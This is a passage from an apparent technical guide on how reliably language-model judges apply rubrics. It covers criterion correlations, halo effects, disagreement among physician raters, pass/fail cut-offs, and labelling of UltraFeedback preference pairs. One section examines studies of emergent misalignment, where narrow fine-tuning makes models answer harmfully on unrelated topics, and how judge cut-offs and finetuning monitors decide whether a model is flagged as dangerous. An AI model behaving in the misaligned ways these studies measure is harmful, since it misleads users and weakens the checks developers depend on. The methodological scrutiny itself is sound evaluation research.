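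Unreadable output may be a third reason for the poor fit. When the code could not find a score, it recorded a tie. This happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores, but for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's in the two runs with the worst fit, and for 40% in another run. A third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores were missing. If the overall verdict was readable in those cases, the equation had to predict it from scores the judge never gave. But unreadable scores can't explain all of the poor fit. QwQ-32B without reasoning had 5% of its scores missing in one run and less than 1% in another, and about 60% of the variation was unexplained in both.

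Together, changing weights and rounding could account for most of GPT-4o-mini's 26%, but they are unlikely to account for DeepSeek's 90%. A developer who found a figure that high would have good reason to distrust the judge's verdicts. Current judges should not be expected to give the same results, because all four models are old, two are fairly small, and the worst results came from reasoning models with their reasoning turned off.

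A good fit doesn't prove that a judge is following the rubric either. If a judge formed one overall impression and used it as the score for each of six criteria, any one of those scores would predict the verdict perfectly. An analysis therefore also needs to examine how the criterion scores relate to one another.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

Feuer and colleagues found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. They call this factor collapse and conclude that the judges could not tell the criteria apart. If so, the rubric lists one criterion under several names and counts it more than once.

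But the scores may correlate because good responses are good in several ways. The correlations appear to compare rankings of whole models, and the set had only 12, ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Almost any sensible criterion would put OPT-125M near the bottom and GPT-4 near the top, so even a perfect judge would produce high correlations.

Individual judgements show much less collapse. In 2024, Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on the same five criteria, looking for a smaller number of underlying qualities that could account for the correlations. They found three, which they named quality, accuracy and brevity. The published results imply that GPT-4o scored correctness, completeness and style as nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, but distinguished them from safety and conciseness. The implied correlations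 between safety and the other criteria were all below 0.2. Conciseness was unrelated to correctness and had correlations of about −0.3 with completeness and style.

Safety's independence, which the researchers found troubling, may have a harmless cause. A criterion can't correlate strongly with anything if almost every comparison on it is a tie, and most models had nearly identical safety scores, as one would expect if few of the requests were dangerous.

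*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much these statistics depend on the responses. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions by including or leaving out particular statements, so the correct verdict on each of ten yes-or-no criteria was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. Its results were readable for 180 of them, and 4.7% of those verdicts were wrong.

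Zhu calculated a measure of internal consistency called KR-20, which rises when criteria tend to be met or missed together. For $K$ criteria with an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, it is roughly

$$\frac{K\bar{\rho}}{1 + (K-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Ten criteria with an average correlation of 0.098 give a KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, of about 0.52. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so it could not distinguish a judge that made mistakes from one that made none. The match is partly luck, since the same number of mistakes scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in overall quality.

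A developer can control for this by having experts score some of the same responses and comparing the correlations between criteria in the two sets of scores. If the judge's scores for correctness and style have a correlation of 0.8 and the experts' scores do too, the judge's correlation is not evidence of a fault. If the experts' correlation is 0.3, either the judge or the rubric is failing to separate two qualities that do differ.

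Lin gives another example of a misleading correlation. Within a single exam question, longer answers got higher marks, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. This was probably because longer answers covered more of what the rubric required, rather than because the judges were biased towards length. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Luna, yet the two models had almost the same average mark.

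For the same reason, a correlation doesn't show how much weight a judge gives a criterion. In the 2024 paper, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores across four judges, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. A model that writes better may also make fewer mistakes, so style could correlate highly with overall scores even if the judges gave it little weight.

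To test the weights directly, Feuer and colleagues altered a strong model's responses one quality at a time. Making them sarcastic lowered the model's score by 96%, compressing them lowered it by 63%, and changing one important fact in each lowered it by 13%. This is better evidence that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave too little weight to accuracy, but the alterations were not of equal size. Sarcasm ran through the entire response, while the factual error in the published example is one sentence in a long answer.

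### Ratings that look more certain than the verdicts

Arena-Hard-Auto ranks models by converting verdicts into ratings. It treats each verdict as a win or a loss, counts strong preferences three times, and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Elo system for rating chess players. Each model receives a strength $s$, and the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

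When Feuer and colleagues repeated their regression on ratings instead of individual verdicts, $R^2$ rose to 0.998, leaving almost no unexplained variation. They argue that converting verdicts into ratings hides real uncertainty.

They blame the assumption that preferences are transitive. A single strength score for each model can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But Arena-Hard-Auto compares every model only with the baseline, so its data contain no such cycles.

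Averaging is a more likely cause of the high $R^2$. If the unexplained part of each verdict has a standard deviation of one point and varies independently between requests, its average over 500 requests has a standard deviation of only 0.045. The small number of models also raises $R^2$. With 12 models and five criteria, the simple equation would explain almost half the variation even in random ratings. The flexible equation has 21 coefficients to fit at most 12 ratings, so its reported $R^2$ of 1.000 was guaranteed.

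A fit of 0.998 is very weak evidence that the judge followed the rubric on any particular request, which is what matters for preference pairs.

Averaging does not remove errors that point the same way on every request. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, telling Llama-3.1-70B to give as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but if the judge favoured length itself, more requests would have made the score more precise without correcting it. The leaderboard publishes confidence intervals, typically about two points either side for the leading models. These show how much the scores would change with a different sample of requests, so they would not reveal a consistent preference for length.

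### Halo effects and the layout of a rubric

Psychologists use the term "halo effect" when scores on different criteria correlate more strongly than the work warrants. Edward Thorndike introduced the term in 1920 after noticing that ratings of the same person for intelligence, industry and technical skill were suspiciously alike. The usual explanation is that raters form a general impression and let it influence every score. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014), a study of school writing tests, found that the rubric itself could cause the excess correlation.

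About 87,000 pupils in Western Australia wrote a story each year, and some 200 trained markers scored the stories on nine criteria. The rubric was a grid, with a scale of 0 to 7 for seven of the criteria and slightly shorter scales for spelling and punctuation. Total scores had three peaks, near 9, 18 and 27, because markers often gave a pupil the same score of 1, 2 or 3 on nearly every criterion. The totals should have been spread fairly smoothly, as the same pupils' scores in reading and mathematics were. For about 55% of pupils, at least seven of the nine scores were the same.

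Humphry and Heldsinger tried three remedies in turn:

- They had nine markers score each story, one criterion per marker, so that nobody knew the other scores. The halo effect remained.
- They rewrote descriptions that overlapped. For example, a story with "a beginning and a complication" almost automatically had "two or more connected ideas", which earned the same score on another criterion. This reduced the effect only modestly.
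- They abandoned the grid. After reading about 100 stories, the test's developers gave each criterion as many levels as they could actually distinguish, which was seven for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. The three peaks, which had appeared five years in a row, were absent in each of the next three years.

The explanation is plausible. A marker who cannot distinguish all the levels of a scale has to choose between some of them on other grounds, and can easily use the score on the neighbouring criterion or an overall impression.

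However, the redesign also replaced several criteria and split punctuation in two, so the layout was not the only change. The missing peaks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because identical scores on nine criteria always add up to a multiple of nine, while a marker's general impression would leave a less obvious pattern on scales of different lengths. A measure of the rubric's internal consistency fell only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94. The new scores had a correlation of 0.92 with a ranking made by comparing stories two at a time. This is a good result for the new rubric, but it doesn't show an improvement without the same figure for the old one. General impressions could also still affect scores under the first remedy, because a marker who scores only vocabulary still reads the whole story.

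The rubric Feuer and colleagues used has both suspect features. All five criteria share one five-step scale, and their descriptions overlap. According to the prompt, short answers "typically score higher" on both correctness and conciseness. Correctness also includes following the user's instructions about style.

In a version of the single-marker test, Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in separate calls. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. Asking for all the scores in one call therefore doesn't fully explain the similar rankings. They could still come from real differences between models, or from a judge that reacts to the whole response whichever criterion it is scoring.

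*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separates halo from real quality more carefully. Twelve language models scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. A statistical model then predicted every criterion score from estimates of the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. If a judge's scores for grammar and argument are both higher than predicted for the same essays, something other than overall quality is connecting them. The paper's first comparison suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human markers. A second, which compared humans and language models on the same tests, found no credible evidence that the language models had more.

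In Sunkavalli's test, making a separate call for each criterion halved the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its language models grade one criterion at a time in its main runs, out of concern about halo. However, separate calls won't help with criteria whose descriptions overlap.

### Why the exam judges agreed

In Lin's study of exam grading, the choice of judge explained just 0.2% of the variation in marks. Another 4.3% came from particular judges treating particular answers more or less generously than usual. When GPT-5.6 Luna was the candidate, making it reason more raised its marks by 0.143 of full marks, while making a judge reason more changed the marks it gave by at most 0.006. These results seem hard to reconcile with findings that up to 90% of the variation in some judges' verdicts is unexplained.

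The two figures measure different things. Feuer and colleagues compared a judge's verdict with its own criterion scores, whereas Lin compared the marks that different judges gave the same answer. Judges could agree perfectly while all ignoring the rubric. Lin's judges also gave no separate verdict, because a mark was just the points awarded. Only six of the 24 questions had more than one criterion, so the study provides little evidence about whether judges can distinguish between criteria.

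The official answers probably account for much of the agreement. When Lin removed them, judges could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that required the official answer, the spread of marks between candidates fell by about two-thirds. Arena-Hard-Auto has no official answers, and the five-criterion prompt instructed judges not to write their own. Its judges had to decide both what was correct and how much correctness mattered.

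Other features of Lin's study make the judge's share look small. The six judges were only two models, each run at three levels of reasoning effort. The share of variation that came from the answers also includes differences between easy and hard questions, which any competent judge would reproduce. On the essay questions, which most resemble chatbot requests, candidates' marks were within 0.04 of one another even with a rubric of 26 levels. Without human markers, Lin could not determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges failed to distinguish them.

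Sunkavalli's results suggest that official answers matter more than detailed criteria. For the 977 Portuguese essays, the judges used the five official criteria of Brazil's national exam, but essays have no official answer. The choice of judge explained 16.7% of the variation in scores, and the average scores of the most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000. Lin's six judges were all within 12 points of their average on the same scale. Sunkavalli's twelve judges were more varied, which must account for some of the difference, but they marked to very different standards even though they all had the same explicit criteria.

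## Disagreement among raters, and the choice of cut-off scores

When raters disagree, as Sunkavalli's judges did, the right fix depends on the cause. If the rubric is unclear, it needs rewriting. If raters hold different opinions, the developer has to choose whose opinion counts or report the split. If a rater was careless, it will help to grade the response again, but not to rewrite the rubric.

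These causes can all produce the same pair of verdicts. Suppose two pharmacists grade Response B, the two-sentence reply about ibuprofen, on "suitably cautious", and one marks the criterion as met and the other as unmet. One may have taken "cautious" to mean mentioning a risk, and the other to mean telling the user to seek advice. They may agree on the meaning but disagree about how much warning an adult needs. Or the second pharmacist may have missed the words "can raise blood pressure".

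Having raters grade the same responses twice helps to show why they disagree. A rater who misread the response will probably correct the mistake, while one with a settled view will give the same verdict again. But a rater who thinks both verdicts are defensible may also switch, so inconsistency doesn't prove carelessness. A rater who is stricter than colleagues on nearly every response probably has a different standard. Raters' written reasons can show whether they interpreted a word in the rubric differently.

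Rewriting a criterion can end a disagreement between raters even when the cause was a difference of opinion. Two pharmacists will rarely disagree about whether an answer "tells the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor", but they may still disagree about whether a good answer needs that advice. The rubric's author has decided this for them, and higher agreement doesn't show that the decision was right.

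### One answer or every reasonable answer

Most rating tasks make the rater pick one option, so a firm view and a choice between equally good options are recorded the same way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this forced choice and compare it with response sets, in which the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. A rating is indeterminate when more than one option is reasonable.

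An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out how a forced-choice rating comes about. Each rater has a stable response set, meaning the options that the rater would consistently accept after careful thought. Carelessness can turn this into a different observed set. If the observed set has more than one option, the rater then has to pick one. For one item, the shares of raters choosing each option are

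$$O = F E \theta^*$$

Here $\theta^*$ lists the share of raters with each stable response set, the matrix $E$ contains the probabilities of careless errors, and $F$ contains the probabilities of picking each option from each set. The formula assumes that $E$ and $F$ are the same for all raters.

Suppose 100 careful raters judge whether Response B is "suitably cautious". Thirty accept only "yes", 30 accept only "no", and 40 accept both. If a quarter of those who accept both pick "yes" when forced to choose, there will be 40 votes for "yes" and 60 for "no". A group in which 40 raters accept only "yes" and 60 accept only "no" would produce the same votes. Yet 70 raters in the first group consider "yes" reasonable, compared with 40 in the second. The developer can't distinguish the two groups from forced-choice data, however many raters they add.

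As a result, the judge that agrees best with people's labels can be a poor one. Suppose a developer wants to block any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. For a certain kind of sarcastic comment, every rater accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic", but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose. One judge also accepts both labels but picks "toxic", so it never matches the human labels. Another judge accepts only "not toxic" and matches them every time, yet it would let all these comments through. The first judge would block them, as the raters' response sets require, if the developer used its response sets instead of its forced choices.

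Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They measured performance by how closely a judge's decisions and estimated rates matched those that people's response sets would give. The judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. The paper's first version reported 34%, from five judges and one dataset of toxic comments.

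However, the researchers simulated those response sets, because the human ratings in the datasets were all forced-choice. As the earlier version explains, they assumed some probability that a rater who chose the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the analysis for a range of probabilities. They took that range from the judges, which gave both kinds of rating. For the fluency of news summaries, the judges' probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The 31% therefore shows how bad the usual method can be under plausible assumptions, but does not measure how bad it usually is.

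Results also varied by task. In the earlier version, which tested eight models, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also gave the most accurate estimates on SNLI, where raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the fluency task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing the judge by that measure added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. This happened even assuming that people never considered a second answer reasonable, because the judges did consider second answers reasonable.

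Response sets are the right standard when a decision depends on what people could reasonably think, as it often does with safety filters. A developer who instead wants to know what most people would choose if they had to pick one answer should collect forced-choice ratings, and a judge that reproduces those ratings is good for that purpose.

The easiest remedy is to change the rating task. The developer can add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or tell raters what to choose when two answers seem reasonable. For a medical rubric, the developer might tell raters to mark a criterion as unmet when in doubt. Where changing the task isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their simulations, 100 such pairs were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

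### Physicians applying HealthBench criteria

HealthBench provides a large record of expert disagreement, because physicians graded many of its responses against 34 of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of one response and one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the pairs. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two raters giving verdicts at random at that rate would have split on about 35% of pairs. The physicians' agreement after correcting for chance was therefore only about 0.37.

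HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another. Disagreement among physicians limits how accurate any judge can appear, because when they are split, any verdict will contradict at least one of them.

To find the source of the variation, Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of it came from differences between physicians and between criteria:

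| Source | Share of variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The low figure for physicians means that few were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty also explained little of the disagreement, and none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference.

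The paper treats the remaining 81.8% of the variance as disagreement specific to the case, but part of it arises because some responses are better than others, which makes verdicts vary even when physicians agree. The size of that part can be roughly estimated from the rate of disagreement. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the probability that two raters differ, which is 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of it, including the 2.4% due to strict and lenient physicians. That leaves about 23 of the 81.8 percentage points for differences between responses that physicians agreed on.

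Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The wording of criteria could still matter, because whether two particular physicians disagree on one case is largely a matter of chance, and even an important cause would explain a small share of the variation. If the criterion explains 3.9%, as in one of their estimates, the disagreement rates for individual criteria have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points around an average of 23%. One criterion could easily split physicians on 15% of cases and another on 30%. When the researchers grouped the criteria by topic, the rates ranged from 19.2% for expressing uncertainty appropriately to 30.0% for seeking more information from the user.

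Vague wording had a detectable but small effect on disagreement. Raters disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about those that called for checking a fact or a step, but this difference and two measures of length together explained 1.2% of the disagreement. As noted earlier, the language models that sorted the criteria showed modest agreement with each other, which may have weakened the result.

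The clearest pattern was in the users' questions. Physicians had separately labelled some questions as having reducible uncertainty, such as missing details that the user could supply, or only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no settled answer. The ibuprofen question has reducible uncertainty because the user doesn't name the blood-pressure tablets.

| Question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
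|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians can agree that a response handled an open medical question well, for example by saying that the evidence is mixed, but when the question leaves out a detail, each physician may assume something different about the patient. This explanation fits the figures, but the comparison did not hold the criterion constant, so some of the gap may come from harder criteria. The labels also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, though, as with the criteria, chance would keep that share low whatever the cause.

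No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same breast biopsies a second time repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) in only 53% of cases. If physicians are nearly as inconsistent when grading HealthBench, much of their disagreement comes from that inconsistency rather than from differences of opinion or faults in the rubric.

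The paper concludes that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much, but this goes further than the evidence, because the researchers compared 34 existing criteria and did not rewrite any of them. A rewritten criterion could also make up for information missing from a question. For example, physicians can apply "Asks which blood-pressure tablets the user takes" with few assumptions about the patient.

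### Judges applying a model specification

Disagreement is easier to trace to the rules when raters explain their verdicts. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested OpenAI's model spec by having Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reason before judging whether a response broke any principle. Across 5,000 responses, Claude objected to 48.1%, Gemini to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time.

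Claude was stricter than o3 overall, but that doesn't explain most of their disagreement. The two disagreed on 32.5% of responses. Given how often each objected, Claude must have been the only objector on about 22.5% of responses and o3 on about 10%. If they differed only in strictness, o3 would almost never have been the only objector.

Zhang and colleagues read through the judges' reasoning and attribute most of the splits to different interpretations, not oversights. They describe three:

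- A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response supplied one, made up of other topics. Claude considered the omission a breach of factual accuracy, while o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false.
- A user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, and the response gave a simplified teaching example. Here o3 treated the example as financial advice that needed a disclaimer, and Claude did not.
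- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the response declined. Gemini approved, citing a principle that lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude objected, because the spec allows models to transform text that users provide.

The judges disagreed on the curriculum case because "factual accuracy" is vague and they took it to cover different things. In the loan case they disagreed about when a rule applies, and one sentence about teaching examples would probably settle it. In the Holocaust case both principles are fairly clear but lead to different answers, so the spec would have to say which takes priority. Defining their terms more precisely would not help.

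Some principles are hard to make precise. In another scenario, OpenAI's models discussed whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions. One response stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both broke the instruction to "assume an objective point of view". Zhang and colleagues note that such a question may have no neutral answer. Raters may therefore disagree about whether a response is objective because they disagree about economics.

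Developers can use such splits to find clauses that need rewriting, but this method misses ambiguous clauses that all three judges read the same way, by coincidence or because they were trained on similar data.

### When different graders make the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often that happens with rubric scores. It compared ordinary language-model judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Judges that work so differently might make different mistakes. Two decision models (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) and three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek graded the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven public benchmarks.

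The researchers took the errors that each decision model made most confidently, 12 from each of seven sets of graded texts, and checked what the three language models had answered. That gives 84 errors and 252 verdicts per decision model:

| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

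The expected rates are high because they allow for the judges' general tendencies. If a judge often gives a 3 to texts that people rated 4 on a certain criterion, it will match another judge's mistaken 3 fairly often, even if the two judges have no closer connection.

"Error" here means a departure from the human label, and many of the labels were uncertain. For 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, more than one person had rated the text, and in 62 of those the raters had disagreed. Some of the shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings that were outvoted. But shared mistakes also occurred where the raters were unanimous, and disagreement among raters can't explain those.

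On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The gap was wide for essays by English learners. In the comparison that included Jev, the judges' average weighted kappa on these essays (which counts near misses as partial agreement) was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels. People gave a 4 or 5 in 36.3% of their scores, while Jev and the language models each did so in at most 4.2%.

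An incomplete rubric could cause this. The judges used criteria written by the researchers, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions and may have learned conventions that the new criteria left out. For example, the top level for grammar mentioned native-like writing, and a judge that took this literally would almost never give a learner a 5. But the Decider used the same criteria and came much closer to the human scores on the essays, so any missing conventions can't have made accurate grading impossible. Similar training data, or a general tendency to avoid top marks, could also explain the other judges' results.

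Adding judges is therefore a weak way to check a rubric. Voting among judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge in this study. If a rubric leaves out a convention that people follow, several judges can agree on scores that are too low, and only a comparison with human raters would reveal the problem.

### Where the cut-off falls

A cut-off can turn small differences in scoring into large differences in results. Suppose a judge scores 100 responses from 1 to 5, giving 10 of them a 1, 15 a 2, 30 a 3, 30 a 4 and 15 a 5. With the same judge, rubric wording and responses, 45% pass if the cut-off is 4, and 75% pass if it is 3.

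The effect is large because so many responses score close to the cut-off. If rewording the rubric moved ten of 100 responses from 3 to 4, the average score would rise by 0.1, but the pass rate with a cut-off of 4 would rise from 45% to 55%. In the experiments described earlier, reordering or relabelling the levels of a scale often moved scores by about a point. A shift of that size doesn't change whether a response passes if its score is well away from the cut-off.

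The cut-off can also decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose that of a second system's 100 responses, 5 score 1, 30 score 2, 15 score 3, 15 score 4 and 35 score 5. If responses need at least a 4 to pass, the second system has the higher pass rate, 50% to 45%. If they need only a 3, the first system does, 75% to 65%.

To compare a judge's decisions with those of human raters, Guerdan and colleagues use two measures. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge passes response $i$ and 0 if not, and let $H_i$ be the same for people. For $n$ responses, decision consistency is the share on which they make the same decision, and prevalence bias is the judge's pass rate minus the people's:

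$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[J_i = H_i] \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i$$

Suppose physicians review the first system's 100 responses and would pass these:

| Judge's score | Responses | Physicians would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | **57** |

With a cut-off of 4, the judge passes 6 responses that the physicians would fail and fails 18 that they would pass. With a cut-off of 3, it passes 21 that they would fail and fails 3 that they would pass. The judge disagrees with the physicians on 24 responses at either cut-off, so decision consistency is 76% for both. But a cut-off of 4 understates the pass rate by 12 percentage points, and a cut-off of 3 overstates it by 18.

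The better cut-off depends on what the scores are for. If the judge decides which medical answers reach patients, a cut-off of 4 is safer than 3 because it lets through 6 bad answers instead of 21. If failing a good answer is the worse error, for example because a person then has to write a replacement, a cut-off of 3 may be better. A developer who only wants to estimate the pass rate would need to correct for the bias with either cut-off.

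A low bias doesn't show that a judge makes good decisions, because opposite errors cancel out. If the judge and the physicians each pass 45 of 100 responses but overlap on only 30, the bias is zero, yet they disagree about 30 responses.

When several people rate each response, the developer needs a second cut-off, for the share of raters who must accept a verdict before it counts. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 raters thought Response B could reasonably be called suitably cautious, but only 40 chose that answer when they had to pick one. If the cut-off is half the raters, Response B meets the criterion when response sets are used but fails it under forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues describe setting this cut-off as a policy decision, because data about the raters cannot determine it.

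The number of judges who must object also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five OpenAI models broke the model spec in the scenarios where those models' responses differed most. The figure was 9.7% when a majority of the three judges had to find a response at fault, and 49.4% when one judge was enough. Quoting either figure without the rule behind it gives a misleading picture of the spec.

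### Cut-offs in studies of emergent misalignment

Some prominent results in AI safety, such as those on emergent misalignment, depend on a judge's cut-off. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and later studies have largely copied their procedure for measuring it.

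*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and, in a separate call, from 0 to 100 for coherence. It excludes refusals, unrelated computer code and any response with a coherence score below 50. It counts the remaining responses as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30.

At least one widely used version of the rubric does not define a score of 30. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took its judge prompts from earlier work and prints them in full. The alignment prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, with 0 as "completely misaligned with human values" and 100 as "perfectly aligned", so the judge has to decide what separates a 25 from a 35. The description of the top score also combines being helpful, safe and ethical, so a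 harmless but useless answer could lose points that would then be counted as misalignment.

The cut-offs for coherence and alignment both affect the reported rate of misalignment. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports results for models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. GPT-4o mini judged 1,200 responses from each model. A model trained on aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent responses, of which 54 (5.88%) scored below 30 for alignment. One trained on scatological preferences gave 1,039, of which 47 (4.52%) scored below 30.

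Part of the gap between the two models comes from the coherence cut-off. As shares of all 1,200 responses, the rates are 4.5% and 3.9%, so the gap shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6. Leaving out incoherent responses is sensible, because gibberish can get a low alignment score without being harmful. But a model that becomes less coherent in training can show a higher misalignment rate without giving more misaligned answers. Leaving out refusals has the same effect. If five of a model's 100 responses are misaligned and 45 are refusals, its rate is 9.1% without the refusals and 5% with them.

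*Position* compares its rates with the 4.01% that another group found after training on deliberately harmful code. The similarity is suggestive, but such small rates depend heavily on the few responses near the cut-off and on whether two judges use the bottom third of the scale the same way.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* adds a further cut-off. It calls a saved version of a model dangerous if more than 6% of its responses are misaligned, a threshold the researchers chose using calibration data. They estimate background noise from 72 responses. In a set of that size, four misaligned responses give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so one response whose score moves from 31 to 29 can change whether the model is called dangerous.

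Other researchers have checked whether their conclusions depend on the choice of cut-off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how easily training makes them misaligned, tried three cut-offs for coherence (30, 50 and 70) and five for alignment (10 to 50), making 15 combinations. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.984 with the ranking from the usual cut-offs, and a minimum of 0.976. Ten of the 15 combinations had that minimum value, so, given the average, the other five must have matched the usual ranking exactly. Swapping two neighbours in a list of eight gives a correlation of 0.976, so the changes were probably tiny.

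The benchmark paper presents this rank correlation as a test of how much the size of the scores depends on the cut-offs, and concludes that the usual cut-offs are representative. A rank correlation can't show that, because it compares only the order of the models. If a higher cut-off doubled every model's rate, the correlation would still be 1.

A study can also avoid the cut-off by comparing average scores. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) did this in its main analysis, then repeated the test using the share of responses below a cut-off. Both methods found emergent misalignment in the same seven of the 23 training runs. This agreement makes the finding for each model more credible, though the paper tested only one cut-off. An average can also hide a few very harmful answers among many good ones, and safety evaluations are usually meant to find those few. Publishing the full distribution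 of scores would let readers apply any cut-off they like.

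## Preference data labelled by language models

To turn a judge's scores into preference pairs, a developer has to choose how to extract the scores from the judge's text, how to combine them, what to do with ties and how large a difference to require. Any of these decisions can put the wrong response in the "chosen" column, even if the rubric is sound.

UltraFeedback is a good dataset for tracing such errors because its labels and the GPT-4 ratings behind them are public, and several groups have examined the ratings.

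### From four ratings to one label

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each one, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had them respond. GPT-4 then graded the responses in two separate ways:

- It saw all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether a response shows how sure it is) and helpfulness. The prompt described every level of the scale, and GPT-4 had to give a reason for each rating.
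- It saw one response at a time, wrote a critique in the role of a tutor, and gave an overall score, with 10 as the maximum.

The overall score is therefore a second opinion and not a total of the four ratings, and a developer can build labels from either. Averaging the four aspects gives them equal weight, which can produce the results described earlier for equal-weight checklists. Suppose a third reply to the ibuprofen question, Response C, is thorough and friendly but gives a maximum daily dose that is twice the safe one. GPT-4 might rate it and the short, correct Response B like this:

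| Aspect | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 4 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 2 |
| Honesty | 3 | 4 |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 5 |
| **Average** | **3.75** | **4.00** |

Response C becomes the chosen response. If truthfulness counted double, Response B would win by 4.0 to 3.6. Overlap between the aspects may reduce this risk. Cui and colleagues describe a helpful answer as useful and correct, so a careful judge should also take points off Response C for helpfulness. None of the four aspects covers harm.

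Averages of four whole numbers from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values, so some responses will tie. Four responses make six pairs, or 383,802 pairs across the dataset. Cui and colleagues report 340,025, and ties probably account for most of the missing 11%.

For DPO, developers often keep just one pair per instruction, with the top-scoring response labelled as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. According to Argilla's *preference datasets for dpo*, a collection of reworked versions of UltraFeedback and similar data, earlier versions picked the rejected response at random and a later one kept all three. If the four responses average 4.5, 4.25, 3.0 and 1.5, a random pick may pair the best response with one that scored a point lower on one aspect or with one that averaged three points lower, and the labels are the same in both cases.

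### A score of 10 for an empty answer

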